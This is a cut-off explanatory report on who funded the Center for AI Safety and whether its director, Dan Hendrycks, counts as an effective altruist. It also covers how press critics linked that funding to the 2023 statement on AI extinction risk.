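# Dan Hendrycks, effective altruism and the funding of the Center for AI Safety

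## What is the Center for AI Safety, and who has paid for it?

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a San Francisco nonprofit that researches the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, recruits other researchers to that work and advocates policies to reduce those dangers. Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded it in 2022, and Hendrycks directs it. CAIS is best known for a one-sentence statement of May 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement.

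Hendrycks is a machine learning researcher with a doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley. CAIS had a little over a dozen employees when TIME profiled him in 2023 (*Dan Hendrycks*). Since that year he has also advised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for a symbolic salary of $1 and no equity, according to his contributor biography from SCAI (*Dan Hendrycks*, 2025).

CAIS has two legal parts. The website of the Center for AI Safety (2025) describes the main one as a 501(c)(3) nonprofit, the American tax category for charities. Donors can deduct their gifts, and in exchange the law strictly limits the organisation's lobbying. The other part, the CAIS Action Fund, was created in July 2023 and is a 501(c)(4). Donors can't deduct gifts to it as charitable contributions, but it may lobby far more, and it does CAIS's legislative work.

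Much of the early money came from people and institutions close to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Part of the movement treats preventing an AI catastrophe as a top priority, alongside or above causes such as global poverty. The movement's biggest institutional funder of this work was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna supply most of its funds. It recommends grants, and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, pays many of them.

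### Open Philanthropy's four grants

Open Philanthropy has published four grants to CAIS, all under its old name and all within twelve months.

| Award date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | $5,160,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $1,433,000 | Philosophy fellowship, a workshop and competition prizes |
| April 2023 | $4,025,729 | General support |
| October 2023 | $1,866,559 | General support (exit grant) |
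| **Total** | **$12,485,288** | |

Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* gives the first amount and links to the other three. General support means CAIS could spend the money as it saw fit. Only the February grant had a narrower purpose. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* describes it as support for a fellowship for philosophers working on AI safety, a workshop on adversarial robustness (how well AI systems hold up against inputs designed to fool them) and prizes for safety competitions at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference.

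The October 2023 award was an exit grant, a last payment that gives an organisation time to find other funders. Open Philanthropy expected it to provide "approximately one year of operational support". It gave no reason for ending its funding and does not appear to have explained the decision elsewhere. Only six months earlier, it had recommended its second-largest grant to CAIS. Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a profile on a site that compiles nonprofit data, puts CAIS's 2024 operating budget at about $7.2 million, nearly four times the exit grant.

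The support appears to have ended there, but this is not certain. Impala also lists Good Ventures among the foundations whose grants CAIS received in 2025, but gives no amount or purpose. Open Philanthropy's page on the first grant, as it stood in 2025, links to nothing after October 2023. Impala's entry could reflect a new grant, a late instalment of an old one, or a lag in how such sites date their data. The lag is a real possibility, because another data site dates the November 2022 grant to 2023. The figures below leave the entry out because it has no amount.

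### The money from FTX

CAIS's first large donor was FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. Bankman-Fried was one of effective altruism's largest funders until FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. FTX transferred at least $6.5 million to CAIS in 2022, according to a court motion reported in Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023).

Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety*, which reproduces figures from the organisation's tax return, lists total revenue for 2022 as $6,660,060. If CAIS booked the FTX transfers as ordinary contributions, they made up about 98% of its first-year income. The remainder is too small to include Open Philanthropy's $5.16 million, so that money cannot be in the 2022 accounts, although its award date is November 2022.

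CAIS had spent little of this when FTX collapsed. Its expenses for all of 2022 were $816,760. It had five employees, and its main activities were a safety workshop at NeurIPS, a competition in detecting hidden malicious behaviour in neural networks, and the launch of the philosophy fellowship. It ended the year with $5.94 million in assets.

This mattered because a bankruptcy estate, which gathers what is left of a failed company for its creditors, can try to recover payments the company made before it failed, including gifts to charities. Lawyers call this a clawback. On 25 October 2023 the FTX estate asked the bankruptcy court in Delaware for permission to subpoena CAIS for information about the donations, as part of an investigation into transfers out of the company. Open Philanthropy's exit grant came in the same month, but no public evidence connects the two.

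How the matter ended is unknown, and CAIS may have returned all of the money, some of it or none. Two Effective Altruism Forum posts by Molly, who followed the case for Open Philanthropy's legal team, cover the estate's dealings with charities in general but don't mention CAIS. According to the first, a court-appointed examiner found that the estate's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations and pursued the largest first. They had collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without suing any of them. That is an average of at most about $1.4 million each, so the lawyers would probably have pursued a recipient of $6.5 million early. The later post, *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, put the deadline for clawback suits at November 2024. A charity was probably safe if the estate had not sued it by then and it had not signed an agreement to extend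 the deadline.

The other funders' shares of the total depend on how much of the $6.5 million was returned. CAIS reported revenue of about $33 million over its first three years, and Open Philanthropy's four grants come to 38% of that. If all of the $6.5 million was returned and is excluded from revenue, they come to 47%.

### Revenue and the other funders

CAIS's revenue more than doubled in 2023 and then fell by over a third. The revenue figures here come from its Form 990s, the yearly returns that American nonprofits file with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS).

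| Year | Reported revenue | Largest funding on the public record |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $6.66 million | FTX, at least $6.5 million |
| 2023 | $16.09 million | Good Ventures, at least $9.19 million |
| 2024 | $10.24 million | Jaan Tallinn, $2.45 million in recommended grants |

The most important publicly named donor since Open Philanthropy's exit is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on existential risk. Tallinn gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises a few wealthy donors on grants and publishes the results. It lists grants from Tallinn to CAIS of $931,000 in 2023, $2,446,000 in 2024, $289,000 in 2025 and $135,000 in 2026. The 2026 award also includes a matching pledge of $357,000, which Tallinn pays only if CAIS raises money elsewhere. One of the 2024 grants, for $300,000, was for research and analysis relevant to the Bureau of Industry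 and Security, the American agency that runs export controls.

Moskovitz joined Tallinn in financing the fund's 2026 round, and many grantees received money from both. CAIS received money only from Tallinn. The same was true of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and of the Centre for the Governance of AI, so it may not reflect anything specific to CAIS.

Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, which collects grants from funders' tax filings, names a wider range of funders. For 2023 and 2024 it lists twelve grants from nine funders, worth $13.0 million. Good Ventures gave $9.2 million and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave $2.5 million. Georgetown University passed on $360,869 from a grant it had received. OpenAI's nonprofit, the parent of a company whose products CAIS warns about, gave $333,333 for safety research in 2024. Manifold for Charity gave $190,000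 for work on removing hazardous knowledge from AI models.

Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt, is not on Grantable's list. It does fund AI safety work. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists it, along with Coefficient Giving, among the main supporters of another safety nonprofit. Any support it may have given CAIS does not appear in these filings.

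### Why half the money has no name on it

The $13.0 million in grants that Grantable found is about half of the $26.3 million in revenue that CAIS reported for 2023 and 2024. The named grants amount to about 66% of revenue in 2023 but only 22% in 2024.

Part of the gap is due to disclosure law. A nonprofit reports its large donors to the IRS, but the public copy of its Form 990 normally omits their names. Outsiders therefore have to search the returns of foundations and charities, which must list the grants they make. Individual donors file no such public return.

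Donor-advised funds further obscure who has paid for CAIS. A donor gives money to a sponsoring charity, such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation or Vanguard Charitable, which then owns it, and the donor takes the tax deduction immediately. Later the donor recommends a grant to CAIS. The sponsor almost always agrees, and it lists the grant in its own return under its own name, so the donor is not named anywhere. At least three of Grantable's nine funders run such accounts. So does National Philanthropic Trust, which Impala lists among CAIS's major funders but Grantable does not list. Impala also puts the largest single grant of 2024 at more than $1.9 million, but Grantable lists no grant of that size for the year.

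Cause IQ lists a $909,000 grant to CAIS from Founders Pledge, a charity that channels the giving of entrepreneurs. The money very likely came from Tallinn, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists a grant of exactly the same amount from him in the second half of 2023.

There may be a second case of double counting. Under Good Ventures, Grantable lists only the two largest of Open Philanthropy's four grants, and the February 2023 grant of $1,433,000 is not among them. That grant and the $22,000 Tallinn gave CAIS in the first half of 2023 add up to $1,455,000, which is $200 less than the Silicon Valley Community Foundation's total of $1,455,200 for CAIS that year. The match could be chance, and no filing confirms a connection. If it is not chance, a good part of the money that seems to come from a separate Silicon Valley funder came from Open Philanthropy and Tallinn, and anyone who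 adds up the lists counts it twice.

A more careful total leaves out the sponsors of donor-advised funds and uses donors' own published lists. Open Philanthropy's four grants, Tallinn's 2023 and 2024 grants, and the remaining named grants then come to about $16.8 million, or 64% of the revenue for those two years, if CAIS booked all of it in that period. The donors of the other $9.5 million or so have not been publicly identified. They could be people inside effective altruism, people with no connection to it, or both.

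### The Action Fund

The Action Fund had revenue of $718,870 in 2023, according to Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*. In 2024 revenue rose to $3,577,153, nearly all of it from contributions. The Action Fund spent $2.39 million that year, including $501,237 on outside lobbyists and $476,914 on lawyers, according to Siviq, which republishes data from tax returns. In the same year it co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Hendrycks was the Action Fund's unpaid president in both years and worked an average of five hours a week in 2024.

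The public version of the return replaces the donors' names and amounts with the word "RESTRICTED". Outsiders would most like to see these details in the records of an organisation that lobbies, but the law does not require them to be public.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists grants from Tallinn to the Action Fund of $420,000 in 2023, $1,000,000 and $1,621,000 in 2024, and $772,000 in 2025. If the 2023 and 2024 grants all arrived by the end of 2024, Tallinn supplied about 72% of the Action Fund's contributions in its first two years. The share may be lower, because grants can arrive months after they are announced. Excluding the matching pledge, Tallinn's awards through 2026 total $3.81 million to the Action Fund and $3.80 million to CAIS itself.

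Open Philanthropy made all four of its published grants to the charity and none to the Action Fund. On the public record, Tallinn is the main funder of CAIS's lobbying, and the donors of the remaining quarter or so of the contributions are unknown.

### Two figures in circulation

In July 2023 the technology news site VentureBeat wrote, in an article on Hendrycks's appointment at xAI, that CAIS "receives over 90% of its funding via Open Philanthropy". *Doomer advisor joins Musk's xAI* gave neither a source for the figure nor the period it covered.

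It does not match any full year. All four grants, including one that Open Philanthropy had yet to make when the article appeared, equal 78% of CAIS's 2023 revenue. The two that Grantable lists from Good Ventures' filings for that year equal 57%. It also does not match CAIS's lifetime up to July 2023. By then Open Philanthropy had awarded $10.6 million and FTX had given at least $6.5 million, so Open Philanthropy's share was at most 62%.

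The claim could fit only the eight months or so between the fall of FTX and the article. The $10.6 million all dates from those months, and the only other grant that can be placed in them with any confidence is Tallinn's $22,000. If the larger donors of 2023 mostly gave in the second half of the year, "over 90%" was a fair description of where CAIS's new money was coming from at the time. It was wrong as a description of who had paid for CAIS, because it left out FTX. It also went out of date within months. Open Philanthropy announced its exit in October, and by the end of 2024 it had provided 38% of all the revenue CAIS had ever reported.

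A critic in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum said that Hendrycks had taken $13 million from Open Philanthropy and FTX. That figure matches the total of FTX's $6.5 million and the first two Open Philanthropy grants, which is $13.09 million. (Its similarity to Grantable's total of $13.0 million is a coincidence.) The critic's figure leaves out the April and October 2023 grants, which bring the two funders' contributions to $19.0 million, so it was too low by almost a third.

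That $19.0 million is 58% of CAIS's revenue from 2022 to 2024. Adding Tallinn's grants to CAIS in those years raises the share to 68%. Whether Tallinn counts as an effective altruist donor is debatable, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list also includes Signal, Our World in Data and many university laboratories. Both percentages treat the FTX money as money CAIS kept.

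## Does Hendrycks consider himself an effective altruist?

Hendrycks says he is not an effective altruist and never was. But a careers programme tied to the movement drew him into AI safety, and Open Philanthropy helped pay for his doctorate about two years before it began to fund CAIS.

### His contact with the movement

The careers programme was 80,000 Hours, a career-coaching organisation that MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) lists among the EA community's resources. Hendrycks took part as a student at the University of Chicago. VentureBeat reported in 2023 that he said this was how he became interested in AI safety. In the question *Dan Hendrycks and EA*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic cited a Boston Globe profile of July 2023 and dated the movement's influence on him to his first year at university.

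Someone he met through the programme reportedly advised him to go into AI. *The Prophet from Missouri* (2025), an online profile, identifies the adviser as Bastian Stern, who later worked at Open Philanthropy. Stern reportedly argued that few careers could do more to reduce existential risk. The profile gives no source for this, so the name and the argument are less certain than Hendrycks's participation in the programme.

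According to the same profile, Hendrycks read *The Limits of Morality* by the philosopher Shelly Kagan in high school, and it motivated him to work exceptionally hard. The book is about how much morality can demand of a person. If the profile is right, he was thinking about large moral demands before he met any effective altruists. Another influence he has cited is *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of machines that surpass human intelligence.

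In 2020, Open Philanthropy gave Hendrycks, then a second-year doctoral student at Berkeley, one of its AI fellowships. It chose ten students from more than 380 applicants and expected to spend about $2.3 million on them over five years, or roughly $230,000 each. It selected for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in making the long-term, large-scale effects of AI a central focus of research. An applicant could meet all these criteria without being an effective altruist, and the fellows were free to decide which research was most valuable. But Open Philanthropy also hoped to build a community, and planned to bring the fellows together once or twice a year.

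The National Science Foundation, an American government agency, also supported Hendrycks through its graduate fellowship, according to his biography at Schmidt Sciences, which made him a fellow in 2023.

### Two interviews and a forum comment

According to the Globe's July 2023 profile, quoted in VentureBeat, Hendrycks claimed "he was never an EA adherent", although he had "brushed up against the movement". Those are the reporter's words. Hendrycks also told the paper that AI safety can be separate from effective altruism and already is. He seems to have been open about the funding, since *The Prophet from Missouri* says he told the Globe that Open Philanthropy was CAIS's primary funder.

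The critic on the EA Forum linked to a Bloomberg interview, published on 27 June 2024, as an example of Hendrycks denying to the press that he was an effective altruist. When the same question appeared on another forum, a reader who had followed the critic's link, apparently to this interview, found no denial there and pointed to the "never an EA adherent" line instead. The interview is therefore weak evidence of what he thinks.

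He then answered the critic himself in a comment on the EA Forum. The commenter, whose username is Dan H, is almost certainly Hendrycks. He mentions starting a PhD in Berkeley, and elsewhere on the forum he posted a page-by-page outline that matches Hendrycks's long paper *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. He must have written the comment on or after the day of the Bloomberg interview, since the question links to the interview.

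In the comment, Hendrycks called the Bay Area EA community "intellectually dissatisfying" on AI risk and said he had felt this way since he started his PhD. He listed his criticisms of the community, added that he did not share a philosophical view common in the movement, and said he hoped AI safety "outgrows EA".

### His complaints about the Bay Area

Two of the complaints are about character. He wrote that the community's ratios of contribution to complaint and of ego to skill were off, meaning that its members criticised more than they built and thought more of themselves than their abilities justified. He gave no examples, so an outsider can't check these impressions.

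He also complained of monoculture and too much deference, a more serious charge because deference makes agreement less informative. If a hundred people believe that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe because they trust the same three thinkers, an outsider who hears them agree has learned only what three people think. He again offered no evidence, but several effective altruists in the thread agreed with him about the flaws.

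His most specific complaint was about method. He thought the community tended to theorise about deep learning systems when it should have let experiments drive its decisions. He qualified this with the word "historically", so he may have thought the habit was fading. Open Philanthropy, at least, was funding experimental work by 2020. His own fellowship supported research on how models perform in unfamiliar conditions and on tests of whether they share human values.

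He had made a similar argument in an earlier forum discussion about Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley. He argued that researchers who claim their work makes AI safer, and not just more capable, should show it in experiments, because common sense is too unreliable a guide to deep learning. He wrote that he still did not understand why some of the methods in his own papers worked. He also pointed out that Meta and others had worked on projects similar to one of Redwood's before Redwood did. He asked whether Meta's researchers were also doing alignment research if Redwood's project counted, even though they weren't motivated by existential risk. He still said he was glad Redwood had pursued the project.

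In the later comment, he linked to a paper to support the point about armchair analysis. It was probably *Safetywashing* (2024), a CAIS paper by Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks. If so, he wrote the comment in July 2024 or later.

In the paper, Ren and colleagues examine whether tests of AI safety measure anything other than general ability. They combined each of 26 chat models' scores on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capabilities score, then checked how closely the models' ranking on a safety test matched their ranking on capabilities. If the two rankings are nearly the same, a company can raise its "safety" score just by training a bigger model.

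MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two common tests of alignment with human preferences, had correlations with capabilities of 78.7% and 62.1%. The capabilities tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the two alignment tests correlated with capabilities about as strongly as the capabilities tests did with each other. Ren and colleagues set out plausible verbal arguments for and against working on alignment, and concluded that such arguments are a poor guide. They found it hard to predict which safety tests would be distinct from capabilities.

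A commenter replied that the paper supported the opposite lesson, that Hendrycks and other experimentally minded researchers had spent too little time on theory. The commenter thought the paper mostly showed that these researchers' benchmarks did little for alignment, and said they had measured something vaguely related to alignment without first working out what a better score would tell them.

The paper supports Hendrycks's general view of method, but it is weak evidence against Bay Area effective altruists. It shows that a persuasive argument is not enough to establish that a test measures safety, and the researchers needed data to find that out. But people who ran experiments also created the faulty tests, and one of the tests the paper examines, ETHICS, comes from Hendrycks's earlier research. Ren and colleagues did not compare Bay Area effective altruists with anyone else.

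### Longtermism, special obligations and desert

Hendrycks wrote that he is not a "strong axiological longtermist" and that he gives weight to special obligations and, "especially", desert.

Strong axiological longtermism is the view that the best options available now are those with the best effects on the far future. The main argument for it is that if humanity survives, future people may vastly outnumber those alive today, so a small improvement in their prospects could do more good than a large benefit to people now.

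Special obligations are duties to particular people, such as one's children, friends or patients. Desert is what people deserve because of what they have done. Taking either into account can change a verdict based only on total future good.

Suppose a woman can spend her savings on medical care for her brother, who was hurt while rescuing a neighbour, or on a project that will help people who have not been born yet. The care would do 100 units of good and the project 110. If only the total matters, she should fund the project. But she may have a duty to her brother that she doesn't have to strangers, and then she could be right to pay for his care although it does less good. What people deserve matters in a different way, because it can change the total. If a benefit counts for a fifth more when it goes to someone who has earned it, the care is worth 120 units, which is more than the project.

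Axiological longtermism is a claim about which outcomes are best, and it leaves open whether people must always bring about the best outcome. Someone could accept it and still think that parents should put their own children first, so special obligations are not much of an objection to it. Desert is a better objection if an outcome is better when people get what they deserve. This would fit Hendrycks's emphasis on desert, though he did not explain it.

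Hendrycks did not say how much weight he gives these factors, so it is unclear how far this separates him from longtermists. If the project in the example did a million units of good, a bonus of a fifth for the brother would make no difference. One commenter asked whether he was still a longtermist, just not a strong axiological one, and Hendrycks's comment is compatible with that. His outline of the paper on catastrophic risks begins with the "hinge of history", an argument longtermists often make that the present may be an unusually important time for the whole human future.

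However, he doesn't need longtermism to justify his work, because an AI catastrophe in the next few decades would kill people who are alive now, including those he has special obligations to.

### Four meanings of "being an EA"

Much of the disagreement in the thread came from the phrase "being an EA", which can refer to a person's history, funding, beliefs or self-description.

Hendrycks has had real contact with the movement. One commenter argued that such a history is a fact that a person can't change by disavowing it. The commenter imagined a Supreme Court nominee who did free legal work for an anti-abortion group's cause, attended its meetings and founded an organisation that gets 90% of its money from the group's allies. If that nominee denied belonging to the group, the commenter argued, people would be right to call the nominee a liar.

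The principle is sound, but the evidence about Hendrycks is weaker than that. A careers programme, a piece of advice and a research fellowship show that the movement influenced him, but none required him to join it. Commenters pointed out that 80,000 Hours also advises people who are not effective altruists. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has criticised the movement and also completed its course, according to VentureBeat.

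The funding from FTX and Open Philanthropy is undisputed, but it is better evidence of the funders' beliefs than of Hendrycks's. One commenter remarked that many people who hate effective altruism would readily take its money. Charlie Steiner, who replied to the question on the second forum, had accepted money from EA organisations and attended EA conferences without being an effective altruist, and saw nothing odd or dishonest in Hendrycks's position. Hendrycks's own explanation is that the Bay Area community was for a long time "the only game in town" on AI risk. Another commenter disagreed, saying that they had met many AI safety scientists with no connection to the movement, and that these scientists attract less notice because they don't publish open letters or have billionaire donors.

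Whether Hendrycks's beliefs make him an effective altruist depends on the definition. Many people who reject strong longtermism still want to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and he may well be one of them. He also shares the concern about AI catastrophe that is common in part of the movement. One effective altruist in the thread told him that he was mistaking a small, like-minded group in one region for the whole movement, and that nobody has to deny special obligations to belong. That correction is fair if he meant to describe effective altruism in general, but he named the Bay Area community, which was the part of the movement that mattered for an AI safety researcher in Berkeley. As another commenter replied, people often stay out of a community because they dislike one section of it.

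Hendrycks clearly does not call himself an effective altruist, but his sincerity is harder to establish because he had reasons to avoid the label whatever he believed. He made all three statements after the collapse of FTX had damaged the movement's reputation. One commenter guessed that the label doesn't benefit established AI safety researchers, so those with serious reservations have no reason to adopt it. Others in the movement describe a wider trend in which people who used to call themselves effective altruists now say only that they work on AI safety.

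A denial to a newspaper may also leave out nuance. Another commenter argued that, on this subject, the press can convey only whether a person's opinions on AI should be lumped together with those of effective altruists. Someone who wants readers to judge his arguments separately will say no, even if the full answer is more complicated.

Hendrycks most likely means what he says, and the forum comment is better evidence of this than either interview. He was writing for effective altruists, not the general public, and he told them things that many of them would dislike. He did have less to lose by then, since Open Philanthropy had made its exit grant the year before. But someone who only wanted to escape a bad label could have stopped at the denial. Hendrycks also gave specific objections, and the one about experiments matches both his research and his earlier writing on the forum.

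## How was the funding used against the 2023 statement on extinction risk?

Few critics brought up CAIS's donors when the statement came out in May 2023. Most said the AI companies whose leaders had signed it were promoting themselves. Journalists were the main ones to link the statement to effective altruist money, first at VentureBeat in June and July and then at Politico in October.

### The statement and its signatories

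CAIS published the 22-word statement on 30 May 2023. Its signatories say that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ...". They give no probability of extinction and propose no policy.

Hendrycks kept the statement short because he wanted the support of experts who disagreed about the specific dangers and remedies. He told the New York Times that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message, as Roose reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). CAIS wrote in its Alignment Forum announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, that it hoped to move the subject further into the "overton window", the range of opinions people can voice without seeming eccentric.

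The idea for the statement may have come from outside CAIS. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, later told Canadian members of Parliament that he had "initiated" it. The text went first to a few prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely about AI's dangers. It then went to the major AI companies, where some employees signed. CAIS verified signatories by email or personal contact.

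More than 350 people had signed by the day of release, and TIME later put the number above 500. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, headed the list. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists signatories known for other work, such as the climate writer Bill McKibben, the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe, Congressman Ted Lieu and Bill Gates.

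### Most critics went after the companies

Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which works on the present harms of AI, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*. In Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses Risk of Extinction*, the linguist Emily Bender said it looked like a "media stunt" that made the companies' technology seem more powerful than it was. In the same article, the researcher Sasha Luccioni argued that companies such as OpenAI were diverting attention from data consent, the legality of their systems and the false information they produce.

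These arguments are about the companies' revenue. If Bender and Luccioni are right, OpenAI benefits from talk of extinction no matter who funds CAIS.

Others disputed the risk itself or its importance. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, told Fortune that such fears distract from "real risks with this technology" (Mollman, 2023). Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called much of the talk "more rhetoric than grounded analysis". Her institute reproduced the remark in *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023).

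In a June 2023 essay for his venture capital firm, a16z, the investor Marc Andreessen divided supporters of AI restrictions into "Baptists", who believe in the cause, and "Bootleggers", who profit from the restrictions, as smugglers profited from the American ban on alcohol. He wrote that a cynic would count some apparent Baptists as Bootleggers because universities, think tanks, activist groups or media outlets paid them to attack AI. He named no organisation in that passage.

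Kyunghyun Cho, a computer scientist at New York University, is the clearest case of a named researcher discussing the statement's funding. In VentureBeat's June 2023 interview *Top AI researcher dismisses AI extinction fears, challenges hero scientist narrative*, the interviewer suggested that effective altruists were funding petitions like this one "behind the scenes". Cho replied that he was no fan of the movement, that it was "driving the whole thing" around existential risk, and that too many people in Silicon Valley had a "savior complex". He did not address who paid for CAIS.

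According to a note in the interviewer's question, CAIS itself reported that over 90% of its funding came from Open Philanthropy. If that is right, "behind the scenes" was a strange way to describe funding that the organisation had disclosed.

### VentureBeat's article, step by step

In July 2023 VentureBeat used Hendrycks's appointment at xAI to introduce readers to effective altruism's links with the leading AI companies. Each of the article's main points about Hendrycks and CAIS implies more than it states.

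| Wording | What it asserts | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| "Doomer" adviser, in the headline | Hendrycks thinks AI may cause human extinction | His view is a kind of pessimism that readers needn't take seriously |
| CAIS gets over 90% of its money via Open Philanthropy, directly after a sentence on the statement | One grantmaker pays for nearly all of CAIS's work | The money explains the statement |
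| The couple behind Open Philanthropy are prominent in the "controversial" EA movement | The donors belong to a movement that some people object to | The objections apply to CAIS too |
| For many EA adherents, an AI catastrophe is the "paramount concern" | Many people in the movement hold this view | CAIS is promoting its funders' beliefs |
| Hendrycks "claims" he was never an adherent; "Still", he receives the money and took part in 80,000 Hours | He has had contact with the movement and its funders | Readers should doubt his denial |

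The assertions are mostly accurate, except for the 90% figure, which was fair only as a description of CAIS's recent income. But VentureBeat did not supply the arguments needed to support the implications. The same facts are consistent with Open Philanthropy having paid for the statement because Hendrycks already believed it.

The word "controversial" is the weakest step in the argument. VentureBeat explained it later in the article by citing experts' concern about a movement supported by "tarnished tech figures" such as Sam Bankman-Fried. Bankman-Fried's conduct at FTX has no bearing on whether AI could kill everyone. FTX's donations of millions of dollars to CAIS would have been relevant, but VentureBeat mentioned Bankman-Fried only as a backer of the movement. The FTX estate filed its court motion about the donations three months later.

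The funding was still worth reporting, because an adviser on safety can influence how a company handles dangerous technology, and readers may reasonably want to know who pays for his other job. VentureBeat also quoted objections that don't depend on the donors. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, said that people often report existential threats as fact, which makes other harms seem unimportant.

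### Politico on the network in Washington

Politico's October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, is a much more detailed account of Open Philanthropy's influence, but it mentions CAIS only once, as the organiser of the May statement and the recipient of a $5.2 million grant. That figure was correct for the first grant, but Open Philanthropy had awarded CAIS about twice as much in total by the time CAIS published the statement.

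Politico reported mainly on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that paid the salaries of AI fellows in Senate offices and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Politico also described Open Philanthropy's grants of more than $15 million to the research organisation RAND in April and May 2023 and $97 million over several years to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

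The AI researcher Deborah Raji told Politico that Open Philanthropy's network would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and other current problems. She also feared that its experts would promote licences for advanced AI, which large companies could obtain more easily than small ones. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, complained that the influence was "all kind of hidden". Both were talking about the network in general, and Politico didn't quote either of them on CAIS or the statement. The argument about licences applies poorly to the statement, which doesn't propose them.

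Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that many of its AI policy grantees did not particularly share its concerns about catastrophic risks. He denied that the funders or their grantees wanted to make money. Dustin Moskovitz, who had invested in Anthropic, promised to put any returns back into philanthropy.

The coverage mixes three arguments about CAIS that need different evidence: that the funder planted the idea of extinction risk, that CAIS depended too much on the funder to disagree with it, and that nobody told the public about the funding.

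### Did the funder plant the idea?

Hendrycks became interested in AI safety through 80,000 Hours, before Open Philanthropy's first known support for him. This timing counts against the claim that the funding prompted his interest. It supports only the weaker claim that the effective altruism movement helped to interest him in the subject.

Krueger was also worried about extinction before CAIS existed. He told the Canadian parliamentarians that he learned about deep learning from Hinton's online lectures in 2012 and was already concerned when he went to study under Bengio. He had hoped to hear good reasons not to worry, but found that almost nobody there was thinking about the problem.

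There is no sign that CAIS funded Hinton, Tribe or McKibben, and Gates had little need for money. Some signatories did have links to the funder. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. But by 2023 Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, so a six-year-old grant is a poor explanation for Sam Altman's signature. Funding is a more plausible explanation for Anthropic, where one of Open Philanthropy's senior staff sat on the board and many early employees were effective altruists. But those ties could have formed because the people involved already agreed about the danger.

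A better version of the argument is that the funding helped the idea spread. In a 2022 Wired article, which VentureBeat quoted, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru argued that billionaires' money had shaped the priorities of the whole field. She wrote it before the statement, but her point applies to it. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* (2023) dates one of the large grants to April, the month before the statement was published. Donors could help the worry reach the front pages without having invented it, and people worried about other harms may have had no comparable funding.

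### Could CAIS disagree with its funder?

CAIS was open to influence from Open Philanthropy in May 2023, when nearly all its traceable new money came from that grantmaker. A grantmaker in that position can influence an organisation without giving orders, because the staff know their salaries depend on its grants.

The statement is a poor test of the funders' influence, because Hendrycks and Open Philanthropy both thought extinction risk deserved more attention. Funders tend to choose organisations that agree with them, so the agreement could be the reason for the grants.

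There is some evidence from the same year that Hendrycks was independent of his funders. In July, while Open Philanthropy was still funding CAIS, he told the Boston Globe that AI safety could stand apart from effective altruism. He also told TIME that "competitive pressures are the largest risk factor". That criticism applies to Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested, as much as to any other AI developer, but Hendrycks made it in general terms. His harsher criticism of the Bay Area movement came in 2024, after the exit grant.

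CAIS took in about $10 million the year after the exit, so it could survive without Open Philanthropy. But Hendrycks could not have known that in May 2023, so he may not have felt free to disagree then. CAIS depended heavily on Open Philanthropy for a time, but there is no known case of the funder preventing it from saying something.

### Was the public told?

Open Philanthropy listed its grants on its website, but the pages don't show when they went online, so it is hard to tell which ones a reader could have found on the day of the statement. The connection soon became public. VentureBeat printed the 90% figure in June, and in July Hendrycks reportedly told the Globe that Open Philanthropy was CAIS's main funder.

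However, people who read only the announcement would not have learned this. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) describes CAIS as a nonprofit that reduces risks from AI through research, field-building and advocacy, and names no donor. Roose's article in the Times also called CAIS a nonprofit without identifying its funders. CAIS had no duty to list them in a press release, but a sentence naming them would have made the charge of secrecy much harder to sustain.

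The gap was larger for FTX, which the 90% figure did not include. Calling the funding "hidden" is therefore more accurate for FTX's grants than for Open Philanthropy's, which were not hidden.

### What Hendrycks answered

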